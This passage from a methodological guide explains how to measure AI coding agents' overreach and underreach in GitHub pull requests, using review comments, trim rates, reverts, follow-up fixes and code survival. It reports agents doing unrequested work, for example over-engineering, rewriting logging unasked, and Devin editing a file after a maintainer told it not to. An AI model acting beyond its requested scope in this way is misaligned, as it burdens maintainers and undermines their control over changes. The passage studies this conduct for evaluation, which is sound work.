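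A current model would probably do better, but the design of the test matters as much as the model. A test with one human annotator can't separate the model's errors from the annotator's. An average over twelve themes is also a poor measure of performance on a rare one. If 5 percent of 571 comments complain about overreach, the test contains only 29 such comments, and a model that finds 21 of them could have a true recall from about 54 to 85 percent.

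It is better to let the model label everything first and then draw the test comments separately from those it flagged and those it did not. Two people label them without seeing the model's answer. Weighting the results by the size of each group then gives the model's recall, *r*, and its false-positive rate, *f*, which is the share of other comments that it wrongly flags. If the model flags a share *m* of all comments, the estimated true share is

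(*m* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

Suppose the model flags 6.5 percent of comments as overreach complaints, with a recall (*r*) of 73 percent and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 3 percent. The corrected estimate of the share of comments that are overreach complaints is (0.065 − 0.03) ÷ (0.73 − 0.03), or 5 percent. Only 56 percent of the flagged comments would be real complaints. The analyst should measure *r* and *f* separately for agent and human pull requests, since the bare suggestions common on agent code may be harder to classify.

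### Comments that point outside the change

Even a perfect classifier can find only the complaints that reviewers made, and reviewers notice some failures more easily than others. The logging rewrite appears in the diff as added lines. The half fix leaves `parse_datetime` unchanged, so the diff may not show that function, and the reviewer has to remember it exists or look for it. If agents overreached and underreached equally often, and reviewers noticed half of the additions but a fifth of the omissions, complaints about overreach would be two and a half times as common as complaints about underreach.

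Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers look beyond the diff. The study covers 92,042 comments by human reviewers on agent pull requests in 2,034 repositories, from December 2024 to September 2026. A program extracted the names of files, functions and other items from each comment and checked whether they already existed in the project outside the files changed by the pull request. It found such a name in 6.5 percent of comments. When the same names were looked up in unrelated repositories of similar size, only 1.1 to 1.4 percent of comments had a match, so few of the references are coincidences. Because the program misses many references, correcting for its measured precision (82 percent) and recall (59 percent) on agent pull requests raises the share to about 9 percent.

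Some of these comments concern missed reuse, where an agent writes code that the project already has. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function existed in a file the agent had not touched. If the diff contains the agent's own version of the function, the comment gets the label "duplicates existing code" and counts as overreach, because the project did not need a second copy. If the agent called a less suitable function instead, the comment is about quality and gets the label "faulty".

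Farrag did not sort the comments by what the reviewers wanted, so 6.5 percent is not a rate of missed reuse. In a small sample judged by language models, 68 percent of the confirmed references on agent pull requests directed the contributor to look at the item, reuse it, follow it or update it. A reviewer who says another file must also change is reporting underreach, and one who cites a file as an example of house style may be reporting neither failure.

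The low share fits the idea that reviewers mostly judge what the diff shows them, but it doesn't prove it, because a reviewer can point out an omission without naming existing code, for example by asking for a test. Owners, members and collaborators named items outside the change no more often than other reviewers did, although they should be better at spotting what is missing. Reviewers also named outside items on human pull requests, and they did so more often in larger repositories for both agent and human pull requests. Farrag found no robust difference between agents and people in that pattern.

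Comments that name a file the pull request later changes are the most promising for studying underreach. Across agent and human pull requests combined, 10.9 percent of the outside files that reviewers named were later changed, 11.7 times the rate for other files in the same directory. The coder can compare each later edit with the original request, though the edit doesn't show that the comment caused it or that the request required it.

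## Separating what reviewers delete from what they add

Many corrections never appear in a review comment because somebody changes the code directly. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) examined logging statements in pull requests. Among pull requests whose first commit touched logging, 5.8 percent of those by agents and 6.0 percent of those by humans drew review feedback about the logging. Corrections usually came in later commits.

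An analyst can find such edits by comparing the code first submitted in a pull request with the code finally merged. Code removed in between may indicate overreach, and code added may indicate underreach.

### Two rates instead of a net change

Suppose the agent in the date-parsing example repairs `parse_date`, skips `parse_datetime` and rewrites the logging module, adding 200 lines in all. Before the merge, a reviewer deletes 50 lines of logging code and adds 30 lines that repair and test the second function. The merged change has 180 lines. Its net size fell by only 20 lines, which looks like a light trim and hides the missing repair completely. Two separate rates keep the edits apart:

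trim rate = agent lines gone at merge ÷ lines first proposed = 50 ÷ 200 = 25 percent

supplement rate = lines added after opening ÷ lines merged = 30 ÷ 180 = 16.7 percent

Rewritten lines inflate both rates because Git records an edited line as a deletion and an addition. If the reviewer had only renamed a variable in 20 of the 50 deleted lines, the renamed versions would account for 20 of the 30 added lines. Counting these lines separately as rewritten lowers the trim rate to 15 percent and the supplement rate to 5.6 percent.

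Agents also delete code, and reviewers may correct that too:

| Edit between opening and merge | Example | Hint | Where it is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a line the agent added | The new logging code goes | Overreach | Trim rate |
| Adds a line the agent did not propose | The reviewer repairs `parse_datetime` | Underreach | Supplement rate |
| Restores a line the agent deleted | The reviewer puts back a test | Overreach | Supplement rate, by mistake, unless the analyst checks the base version |
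| Removes old code the agent left in place | An obsolete date format goes | Underreach | Neither rate |

The case in the last row may be common. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared patches from five models with the developers' patches on a benchmark of real Python issues. Even on tasks that all five models solved, their patches left in place an average of 28 to 35 percent of the lines the developer had deleted in each task. Some of those patches may be valid alternatives. But when the old code should have been removed, a reviewer who finishes the removal adds no lines, so the supplement rate misses the underreach. It makes sense to report restored lines and further deletions of old code as two extra counts.

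### Matching the versions

1. **Fetch three versions.** These are the *base*, from which the branch started, the *opening* version and the *merged* version. Copilot can open a draft before it has written anything, so for drafts the analyst should take the version at the moment someone marks the pull request ready for review. Otherwise an empty draft followed by 200 lines of the agent's own work has a supplement rate of 100 percent.
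2. **List what the agent proposed.** This is the difference between the base and opening versions, without files that a program generates automatically.
3. **Match functions or lines.** A parser can turn each file into a *syntax tree*, a structured outline of the code, and identify every function by its file, class and name. Matching functions is more robust to reformatting, while matching lines also catches cuts inside a function.
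4. **Discount renames and moves.** A function that moves to another file would otherwise count as one deletion and one addition.
5. **Exclude changes from the main branch.** Contributors often update their branch with other people's recent work. If that brings 500 new lines into the example, a direct comparison of the opening and merged versions finds 530 added lines out of 680, a supplement rate of 78 percent. The remedy is to compare the merged version with the main branch just before the merge, which already contains the 500 lines.
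6. **Record who wrote each later commit**, and who asked for it if the discussion shows that.

An analyst also has to choose how to average the rates across pull requests. If all lines are pooled, one very large pull request can dominate the result, while the median trim rate will often be zero because most pull requests have no revisions. The analyst can report the pooled rate along with the share of pull requests that lost any agent code.

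### Who made the later edits

Three studies of AIDev give very different impressions of how often people commit to an agent's branch. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025, and finds that the same person reviewed and committed code in 78.9 percent of them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) covers merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in projects with at least 500 stars. Excluding Codex, agents wrote every commit in 54.1 percent of these, and the other 45.9 percent had at least one commit not marked as an agent's. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merges by hand and found commits by a reviewer in 7.7 percent.

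Most of the gap probably comes from how the two studies attribute commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that fewer than 2 percent of Codex's commits carry a marker and that the rest appear under the developer's login, so they left Codex out of this measure. Raida and Hou included Codex and counted every unmarked commit as human. The 78.9 percent therefore seems to be largely Codex's work. Even for the other agents, an unmarked commit may be unsigned agent code or a routine update from the main branch.

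Authorship can also mislead in the other direction. When a reviewer tells the agent to remove the logging changes, the agent writes the commit but the reviewer made the decision. Duma and colleagues treat "agent steering" as a separate kind of review comment for this reason. Another study based on AIDev, presented at the 2026 MSR conference, sorted developers' interventions in agent pull requests into 42 kinds of action. Direct code changes made up only 17.1 percent of the interventions. Guidance, which mainly restricted what the agent did and enforced the project's conventions, made up 58.0 percent, decisions 21.2 percent, and operational steps 3.7 percent.

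Restricting the agent is close to complaining about overreach, but the 58.0 percent also covers conventions, which have little to do with scope. The study also found that people intervened in 52.2 percent of agent pull requests and 83.6 percent of human ones, and that interventions in agent work involved more rewritten code and took longer. Counting only human commits would miss most of this activity, so the two rates should include every later edit, with its author and requester in separate columns.

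### How many new functions disappear

Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, applied much of this method to whole functions. (Kan Watanabe led this study, and Miku Watanabe led the earlier one on Claude Code.) They studied the 1,664 merged agent pull requests that changed Python code in AIDev's 100-star subset, which came from 197 projects, with data to August 2025. They used syntax trees to find 12,343 functions that existed when the pull request opened but not in the base version, then checked which were still there at the merge. A refactoring detector called ActRef followed renames and moves through every intermediate commit. In earlier tests, its precision was 78 percent and its recall was 91 percent, so some recorded deletions may really be moves.

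Developers or agents deleted 323 of the functions, or 2.6 percent, before the merge. About three quarters of the pull requests had no revisions, so all the deletions came from the other 397. Those contained 3,257 of the functions, which puts the deletion rate in revised pull requests at 9.9 percent. Deleting whole files contributed 3.9 of those 9.9 percentage points, so a few large cuts may account for much of the total.

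These figures count whole functions rather than lines, so a function that lost half its body counts as surviving. They exclude functions that Copilot added after opening a draft. The study also has no human group, so it can't show whether people propose fewer unnecessary functions than agents do.

The researchers then trained a model to predict, when a pull request opens, which functions will be deleted. It uses 23 features, such as length, complexity and the number of words in the function's name. Deleted functions tended to be longer and to have longer names. The model scores a randomly chosen deleted function above a randomly chosen surviving one 87.1 percent of the time (its *AUC*), compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its precision is 4.9 percent, so about 19 of every 20 functions it flags survive.

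Both numbers can be true because deletions are so rare. The test excludes functions that went with a whole file, which leaves roughly 196 deleted functions and 12,020 survivors. The model finds 82.5 percent of the deleted ones, or about 162. A precision of 4.9 percent then implies about 3,140 false alarms, or 26 percent of the survivors:

162 ÷ (162 + 3,140) = 4.9 percent.

Random guessing has a precision of 1.5 percent, and the model's precision is more than three times that. A reviewer who read only the flagged functions would read 27 percent of all functions and see more than four fifths of those that will be deleted. That could save time, but the flagged share would be a very poor estimate of overreach because it is about 17 times the share that anyone deleted.

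The model's features also don't describe the user's request, so it predicts deletion for any reason, including reasons unrelated to scope. Quality and scope can diverge. In one example from *What to Cut?*, GPT-4o, an older model tested for comparison, predicted that a function would survive because it was readable and followed good practice, but the function was deleted.

### What the revisions contain

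The study of Claude Code by Watanabe and colleagues shows what people and agents do in later commits. The researchers read all 214 revised pull requests, 45.1 percent of the merged Claude Code ones from February to April 2025, and gave each as many labels as it needed:

| Kind of revision | Share of the 214 | Possible bearing on scope |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 47.7% | Usually neither: the work was faulty |
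| Documentation | 29.0% | Underreach if the request required it |
| Refactoring | 27.1% | Overreach if it removes needless structure |
| Style | 23.4% | Neither |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% | Underreach if the project requires it |
| Tests | 16.4% | Underreach if the project requires them |
| New feature | 15.4% | Underreach or a new request |
| Build settings | 14.0% | Underreach if the change needed them |
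| Automated checks | 7.0% | Underreach if the change needed them |
| Performance | 1.4% | Usually neither |

Faulty work was the most common reason for a revision, so even a precise count of changed lines would mostly measure quality. The labels also don't show whether the agent did too much or too little. One documentation revision removed an outdated section on optional dependencies that the agent should have deleted along with the related code. This is underreach, even though the revision only removed text.

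Revised pull requests from agents and people underwent similar amounts of revision. Both groups had a median of two later commits. The number of lines changed in those commits was 94 percent of the size of the first submission for the median agent pull request and 121 percent for the median human one. None of the differences in the number of commits, files or lines was statistically significant. Claude was credited as a co-author on 34.1 percent of the 873 revision commits.

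However, the researchers measured changes from the first commit instead of the version first submitted in the pull request. If an agent made three commits before opening the pull request, the last two counted as revisions even though no reviewer had seen the code. The 45.1 percent figure therefore probably overestimates changes made during review.

### Other reasons for cutting and adding

*What to Cut?* warns that a deletion may result from a changed requirement, a design decision or a merge with existing code. If the maintainer decides during review to drop support for European dates, the agent's correct repair is deleted and the trim rate is 100 percent, though the agent did what she had asked. A duplicate function normally counts as overreach, but the agent could not have known if a colleague merged the same function the day before.

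Additions are at least as ambiguous as deletions. Watanabe and colleagues describe a revision in which a developer extended an agent's basic pull request review feature to support multi-line comments. They present this as something the agent had missed, but if the original request mentioned only basic reviews, multi-line support was a new request.

A human baseline removes some of this noise, because plans also change and new ideas also come up during work on people's pull requests. It would remove all of the noise only if such changes and ideas were equally common in both groups. They may be more common in agent work, since a developer can ask an agent for one more feature with very little effort.

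Both rates also miss overreach that nobody noticed and pull requests that maintainers rejected outright. They exclude edits made before the pull request is opened, although *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that developers tend either to keep accepted completions almost whole or to delete them. Measuring deletions after the merge requires a separate code survival metric.

### Histories that hide the edits

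The method fails if the pull request's original version is gone. In the example, the main history after a squash shows the 180 merged lines but not the 50 that a reviewer removed. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) reports that 35 to 65 percent of pull requests in the projects it examined have several commits that a squash would erase from that history. It found at least one squash merge in 39 percent of public projects with more than 1,000 commits by October 2025. This is an undercount because projects can change the message used to identify squash merges.

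The pull request itself normally keeps the original commits after a squash, but a *force push*, which replaces the branch on the server with a different history, can remove them from there too. If a developer deletes the logging code, folds the deletion into the agent's commit and force-pushes the result, the pull request looks as if the agent never wrote that code. *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) reconstructed 166.7 million force pushes across 19.9 million repositories. Rebasing, which rewrites commits onto a newer base, causes the same problem, and *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) calls for recovering the original commits before studying what happened in review.

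The safest approach is to save the first version of a pull request as soon as it appears. For older pull requests, the analyst can find force pushes in GitHub's event timeline and try to fetch the commits they replaced. If that fails, the trim rate should be recorded as unknown rather than zero. Dropping these cases may bias the results somewhat, since Nachuma and Zibran (2026) found that pull requests with force pushes are less likely to be merged.

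### Checking deletions by hand

A sample of deletions can show how many were about scope. The analyst should draw pull requests first and then one deleted block from each, so that a single large cut doesn't fill the sample. The analyst should also weight each block by the number of deleted lines it represents. Two annotators read the original request before looking at the deleted code, the commit that removed it, any nearby comments and whatever replaced it. Each then independently labels the block as unrequested, over-engineered, duplicate, faulty, moved, correct until the requirements changed, or unclear.

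*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) offers usable criteria for over-engineering, including new classes or functions that the reference solution doesn't need, options for flexibility that nobody required, and a general solution where a specific fix would do. A pull request seldom has an independent reference solution, so annotators have to use the request and the project's rules to judge what was needed.

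Running the tests can help coders judge whether a deleted block was needed. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, removed one block of a finished patch at a time and reran the tests. A coder can do the same to the opening version, removing only the block that the reviewer later deleted. If a test fails, the patch needed that block, and the reviewer probably replaced it or changed the requirement. If all the tests pass, that suggests the block was unneeded, but the evidence is weaker, because 33 percent of the code blocks in developers' own patches were also unneeded by this standard. The check is also of little use for deleted tests, since removing one rarely makes another fail.

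The 323 deleted functions in *What to Cut?* are few enough for two people to read them all. If they judged 35 percent to be overreach, that would be 113 functions, or 0.9 percent of the 12,343 that agents proposed. That share would be a minimum for those merged pull requests, because it leaves out unneeded functions that nobody removed before the merge.

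## Detecting reverts and follow-up fixes after a merge

If reviewers miss a problem in an agent's change before the merge, a later commit may revert the change or fix the problem. The original pull request often shows no sign of this, so the analyst has to search later commits for reverts and fixes and work out which earlier change each one concerns.

### Finding reverts

Many reverts are easy to find because Git and GitHub label them. The `git revert` command creates a commit titled `Revert "<original title>"` and includes the *hash*, or unique identifier, of the commit it undoes. GitHub's revert button opens a new pull request that references the original. Unless someone edits this text, an analyst can use it to match the revert to the exact change it undoes. If a pull request's commits were squashed into one, the analyst should search for the hash of that commit on the main branch, not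 the hashes from the agent's branch.

Searching messages for the word "revert" finds more cases but is less reliable. Someone may write "revert to the default font" without undoing any particular commit. The word also appears in reverts of reverts, which restore the original change.

People also undo changes without using `git revert`. To find these cases, the analyst can swap the additions and deletions in the original diff and look for a later commit that matches the result. This works regardless of the commit message, but it can miss a revert if somebody edited the same lines in the meantime. Very short changes sometimes match by accident, since one person may switch a setting on and another may later switch it off for an unrelated reason.

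Reverts are hardest to find when a maintainer undoes only part of a change by hand, but these cases are often the most informative about scope. In the date-parsing example, the maintainer might delete the unrequested logging rewrite in a commit called "Clean up logging" and keep the date fix. That commit has no revert message and only partly matches the reverse of the original diff. To find such cases, the analyst can list later commits that remove most of the lines an agent added to a file, and then read them.

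### How the counting rule changes the rate

Published revert rates range from under 0.2 percent to 14.5 percent, largely because researchers count different things:

| Source | What counts as a case | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | A reverted pull request, April 2026 | 0.24–0.34%, depending on size | 0.29–0.36% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | A reverted commit, to autumn 2025 | Claude Code 1.1%, OpenHands 1.38%, Aider 0.17% | 1.6%, 1.03% and 0.90% in the same projects |
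| Oukay and colleagues | A pull request that contains a reverting commit, to August 2025 | 2.66% | No figure |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | A merged pull request whose most-changed file has a revert-style commit within 90 days, merges to July 2025 | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |

The high rates in *Not All Agents Are Equal* probably include many reverts of other people's work. The study flagged revert-style commit messages on the file that each pull request changed most, but it doesn't describe checking whether the revert targeted that pull request. If 1.6 percent of a project's commits are reverts and a file receives eight commits in 90 days, there is about a 12 percent chance that at least one of them is a revert, even if the agent's change had no faults.

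The same rule applies to agents and people, so a comparison might still be useful. Codex's rate is about half the human rate, and a lack of later activity doesn't explain the gap, because the files Codex changed received slightly more later commits than the human files did. But the human pull requests come from 810 repositories that contain only 9,750 agent pull requests in total, while the Codex rate is based on 17,756. At least 8,000 of those must come from other repositories, where reverts may be less common.

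In *rise of the overnight agents*, Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, compares agent and human pull requests by the same developers. Among pull requests that changed more than ten files, developers reverted 2.57 per 1,000 of the agent ones and 3.57 per 1,000 of the human ones, though Greptile had expected them to revert the agent ones more often. Among single-file pull requests, they reverted 3.36 per 1,000 of the agent ones and 2.99 per 1,000 of the human ones. At rates this low, the single-file difference would be statistically significant only with nearly 180,000 pull requests in each group.

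### Reverts inside a pull request

Oukay and colleagues found at least one reverting commit in 2.66 percent of 33,580 agent pull requests (about 893). The share ranged from 0.7 percent for Codex to 7.6 percent for Copilot. They write in the abstract that people judged the changes unsuitable "after integration", which suggests reverts after a merge. But they also write that the agent pull requests "contain" the reverting commits, whereas a commit that undoes a merged change normally belongs to a later pull request or goes directly to the main branch.

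The commit count also suggests that most of the reverts happened on the agent's own branch, before any merge. The study covers 86,315 commits, close to the 88,576 that AIDev attaches to pull requests in its 100-star subset. Haque and colleagues, who used the same dataset, describe a table that lists the commits associated with each pull request. A few reverts may come from pull requests made only to undo older work. The abstract doesn't make clear whether the reverts came before or after a merge, so 2.66 percent should not be used as a post-merge revert rate.

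This reading would also explain much of the difference between agents. In AIDev's more popular repositories, the median merged pull request has one commit for Codex and four for Copilot. A pull request with only one commit has no earlier commit on its branch to revert.

A revert before the merge can be good evidence of overreach. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe a pull request in which Devin edited a file and the maintainer told it not to. Devin's next version undid only part of the edit, so the maintainer wrote, "you still edited the file, just revert the whole thing". Devin complied, and the pull request was merged. Because review had caught the edit, there was nothing to revert after the merge.

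Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits to find out why people or agents had undone the work. Out of 497 cases, the most common categories were unintended side effects and over-engineering (111 cases, 22.33 percent), functional incorrectness (110, 22.13 percent), code quality (88, 17.71 percent) and dependency management (62, 12.47 percent). They conclude that agents struggle primarily with scope management and contextual understanding. The ranking of the top two categories gives that conclusion little support, because the first leads by only one case and mixes overreach with the side effects of in-scope changes.

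### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

Most follow-up fixes don't name the change that made them necessary. The standard way to find it is *SZZ*, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published the method in 2005:

1. Find commits that fix bugs, using words such as "fix" in the message or links to bug reports.
2. List the lines that each fix deleted or changed.
3. Run `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, on the version just before the fix.
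4. Discard any commits made after someone reported the bug, and treat the rest as the cause.

SZZ can identify the wrong commit because it assumes that the lines a fix replaced were faulty and that the last commit to change them introduced the fault. A commit that only reindents a file becomes the last to change every line in it, so SZZ may attribute older bugs to that commit unless the analyst ignores whitespace changes. If a fix also tidies unrelated code, SZZ traces those lines to commits that didn't cause the bug. Some bugs have no cause in the repository, such as those that appear when an outside service changes its data format.

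Underreach is especially hard for SZZ to detect. If somebody completes the half fix a month later by repairing `parse_datetime`, the repair replaces lines the agent never touched, so SZZ attributes the bug to whoever wrote them, perhaps years ago. If the agent omitted a needed check, the fix may only add lines, which leaves SZZ no deleted lines to trace.

When an agent overreaches, SZZ can miss a bug the agent caused or blame the agent for one it didn't cause. If the new logging module breaks a script and the maintainer repairs the module, SZZ correctly traces the bug to the agent's commit. If she adapts the script to the new log format instead, SZZ traces the bug to the script's author. If an agent needlessly reformats a file, SZZ may blame the agent for bugs that were already there.

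Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and found that the agent pull requests were about as likely, or less likely, to introduce bugs. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. If they traced bugs through replaced lines, as SZZ does, this result concerns faulty code that agents wrote and provides little evidence about work they left out.

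### Follow-up fixes within 30 days

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues linked whole pull requests instead of individual lines. They started with merged pull requests in AIDev repositories with at least 500 stars, and for each one looked for a later pull request that met four conditions:

- it merged in the same repository within 30 days;
- AIDev's task labels classified it as a fix;
- it changed at least one of the same files;
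- at least one shared file was not boilerplate, such as a changelog or an automatically generated file.

Pull requests that meet these conditions are candidate fixes, because two unrelated bug fixes can easily touch the same file. Two of the researchers independently labeled 50 candidate pairs, using the titles, descriptions, commit messages and diffs of the shared files. They labeled each pair as a direct fix of something the earlier change had introduced, a related edit, or an unrelated edit. They agreed on whether the pair was a direct fix in 45 of the 50 cases (kappa 0.77).

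A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the remaining 2,510 agent pairs and 2,206 human pairs. The researchers had developed its instructions on the 45 agreed cases, so they tested it on 100 new pairs, half from each group. One researcher relabeled these pairs and, in each group, confirmed 27 of the 30 that the model had labeled direct fixes, a precision of 90 percent.

| Agent | Merged pull requests followed for 30 days | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix | Verified fixes opened by the same agent |
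|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2,049 | 24.8% | 5.5% | 59.2% |
| Devin | 1,519 | 21.5% | 3.7% | 72.7% |
| Copilot | 721 | 23.4% | 3.5% | 95.0% |
| Cursor | 153 | 15.7% | 5.2% | 7 of 8 |
| Claude Code | 63 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 0 of 2 |
| All | 4,505 | 22.9% | 4.5% | 69.6% |

Shared files on their own are a misleading sign of a follow-up fix. Of the agent pull requests, 22.9 percent had a candidate fix, but only 4.5 percent had a verified one. Correcting for the model's precision lowers the verified rate to 4.1 percent.

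Counting the fixes that the model or the linking rules missed would raise the rate again. The model rejected about 2,300 agent pairs. If one in twenty of those was a real fix, that would add about 115 to the 263 that the model and the annotators accepted. The linking rules also exclude fixes that were in other files, took longer than 30 days or were part of a larger feature. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their rates as minimums.

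### Comparing agents with people in the same repositories

For a fair comparison, the researchers restricted both groups to the same period, ending on 28 June 2025. A verified fix followed 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68 percent) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34 percent). They express the gap as an *odds ratio*. The odds of a fix are the number of merges with one divided by the number without:

agents: 74 ÷ 1,938 = 0.0382

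people: 95 ÷ 3,968 = 0.0239

odds ratio = 0.0382 ÷ 0.0239 = 1.6

When an event is this rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two percentages, so agent merges were about 1.6 times as likely to need a fix.

That comparison could still be wrong if agents work in more bug-prone projects. Suppose that 10 percent of merges in one repository need a fix, whoever wrote them, and 1 percent do in another. If agents contribute 900 merges to the first and 100 to the second, and people contribute 100 to the first and 900 to the second, the overall rates are 9.1 percent for agents and 1.9 percent for people, even though agents and people are equally reliable within each repository.

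*Stratification* avoids this by comparing agents and people within each repository and then combining the results. For a repository with *n* merges, let *a* and *b* be the agent merges with and without a fix, and *c* and *d* the human ones. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which the researchers used, is

the sum of *ad* ÷ *n* over all repositories ÷ the sum of *bc* ÷ *n* over all repositories.

The ratio is exactly 1 in the invented example. In the real data, it is 1.62 across 218 repositories with merges from both groups, with a 95 percent interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The mix of repositories therefore explains almost none of the gap. The interval is wide because fixes are rare, and repositories without any fix add nothing to either sum.

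Stratifying by repository doesn't make the tasks alike, and agents may have worked on parts of the code that change more often. The odds ratio was already 1.41 for candidate fixes, which partly reflect how often the files change. Still, another comparison cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) points the same way. Agent code needed corrective changes at 1.49 times the human rate, though it disappeared at a similar rate.

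### Who makes the fix

For agent merges, the same agent opened 69.6 percent of the verified fixes, people opened 27.4 percent and other agents opened 3.0 percent. For human merges, people opened 89.1 percent. Excluding Codex, whose commits carry almost no authorship markers, 76.4 percent of the fix pull requests that agents opened contained only agent-authored commits.

When the public record shows an agent fixing its own work, a developer may have noticed the bug and told the agent to repair it. Half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week, so some may be continuations of the original job. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that a pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix after the merge, with the number of files held constant.

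Looking only for fixes that name the earlier pull request would miss most of this. Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, found references to just 4.2 percent of AIDev's agent pull requests in its 100-star subset. They labeled all 88 references that agents had made and 125 of the 1,922 that people had made:

| Purpose of the reference | By agents | By people |
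|---|---|---|
| Fix | 46% | 30% |
| Revert | 11% | 9% |
| Deprecate, or mark as obsolete | 11% | 2% |
| All corrective purposes | 68% | 41% |

Agents referred to their own earlier pull requests in 84 of the 88 cases. About 40 of the 88 (46 percent) were fixes, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified about 183 fixes by the same agent in a smaller part of the dataset. Most of those 183 probably didn't mention the pull request they repaired.

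A higher share of agents' references were corrective, but people made far more corrective references in total because they made 22 times as many references overall. More than half of the human references were also AI-assisted, so the two columns don't cleanly separate agents from people.

### Fewer reverts and more fixes

In the census of Khosravani and Mockus, people and agents reverted 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits and 1.6 percent of human commits in the same projects. This lower revert rate and the finding that agent merges need more fixes can both be true, because developers can sometimes fix a faulty change instead of reverting it. If a developer can ask an agent to repair the change in a few minutes, she has less reason to revert it, so agent code could have fewer reverts and more fixes even if it contained more faults.

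The samples also hardly overlap. Claude Code accounts for only 63 of the 4,505 agent merges that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, while the census covers commits, including those made directly, without a pull request. The census gives no rule for identifying reverts. In its results, OpenHands had a higher revert rate than people (1.38 against 1.03 percent), and Aider had a much lower one.

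Some of the census's evidence on bugs seems to favor agents. Khosravani and Mockus used a simplified version of SZZ. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file, then divided the share of such cases by the agent's share of all commits. A ratio of 1 would mean that agent commits preceded human bug fixes as often as expected by chance. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

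These ratios leave out the bugs that agents fixed, which could matter a great deal if the pattern Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found also holds for direct commits. Suppose agents and people introduce bugs equally often, but people fix 27.4 percent of agents' bugs and 89.1 percent of each other's. If agents write a small share of commits, the ratio would be about 0.274 ÷ 0.891 = 0.31, almost the same as Claude Code's 0.33, even with no difference in quality.

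Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against line-by-line SZZ on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed on whether an agent or a person had caused the bug in 99 percent of them. But line-by-line SZZ attributed only 1.1 percent of the cases to agents, so always attributing the bug to a person would have matched it about as often. They call these ratios the weakest of their quality results, because 15 to 46 percent of the later commits are missing from the archive and the true previous commit is often unknown.

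They also found bug-fix keywords in 55.4 percent of Claude Code's commits and 41.8 percent of human commits in the same projects. They think this is because developers give agents more maintenance work. That is plausible, but an agent that often fixes its own mistakes would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing the two explanations would require tracing each fix to whoever introduced the bug.

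### Reverts and fixes as evidence about scope

A team may fully revert a pull request because the agent overreached, the code had a bug or plans changed. The revert message sometimes includes the reason, but "breaks production" could describe either a faulty date fix or an unrequested logging module.

Unwanted additions rarely lead to a revert if they work. On a benchmark, Goel and colleagues found that 2,717 of the 15,191 blocks of code in agent patches that passed the tests were unneeded. In a real project, a maintainer who discovers such a block months later may decide that removing it is not worth the risk.

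Revert rates can be a weak measure of overreach, as a hypothetical example shows. Among 1,000 merged agent changes, 160 include unrequested work. That work breaks something in 16 of them, and maintainers revert eight of those 16. They also revert 20 changes for ordinary bugs, so the revert rate is 2.8 percent. If the agents stopped overreaching altogether, the rate would fall only to 2.0 percent. It would fall by the same amount if reverts for ordinary bugs dropped from 20 to 12.

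Follow-up fixes can reveal underreach, but the definition of a verified fix may exclude some cases. When someone repairs `parse_datetime` after the half fix, an annotator could call this a direct fix, because the agent's change made the two functions disagree, or a related edit, because the agent never touched `parse_datetime`. If the functions are in different files, the two changes don't become a candidate pair. To measure underreach, the analyst should use a separate label for edits that finish the agent's work and search for them in other files too, starting with later pull requests that link to the same issue.

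Reverts are most useful for studying scope when someone then merges a smaller version of the same change. For example, if a commit fixes a date bug and also rewrites the logging, a maintainer might revert it and merge only the date fix the next day. An analyst can compare the two versions to find what she left out, then check whether the original request had asked for it.

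## Measuring how long merged agent code survives

Most merged changes are never reverted or given a verified follow-up fix, but later commits may still rewrite or delete parts of them. *Churn* is the share of newly added code that later commits rewrite or delete within a set period. *Code survival* is how long added lines stay unmodified, or the share still unmodified at a given date. If later commits change 50 of an agent's 200 lines within 30 days, the 30-day churn is 25 percent and the 30-day survival is 75 percent. Measurement usually starts at the merge, although an analyst with data from an interactive tool can also measure how much code survives from the session into a commit.

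### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Data collection always ends before some lines have changed. Suppose an agent wrote ten merged lines. Two change on day 10, one changes on day 60, and four last through day 90. The other three were merged 30 days before data collection ended and were still unchanged. Counting 7 of the 10 lines as survivors assumes that the three recent ones will also last 90 days. Leaving those three out gives 4 of 7, or 57 percent, but ignores the fact that they lasted 30 days.

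A *Kaplan–Meier curve* uses each line for as long as anyone observed it. At every date on which a line changes, the analyst multiplies the running total by the share of observed lines that didn't change:

after day 10: 1 − 2 ÷ 10 = 80 percent

after day 60: 80 percent × (1 − 1 ÷ 5) = 64 percent

Only five lines are counted on day 60, because two had already changed and three were no longer under observation. Lines that had not changed when their observation ended are called *censored*.

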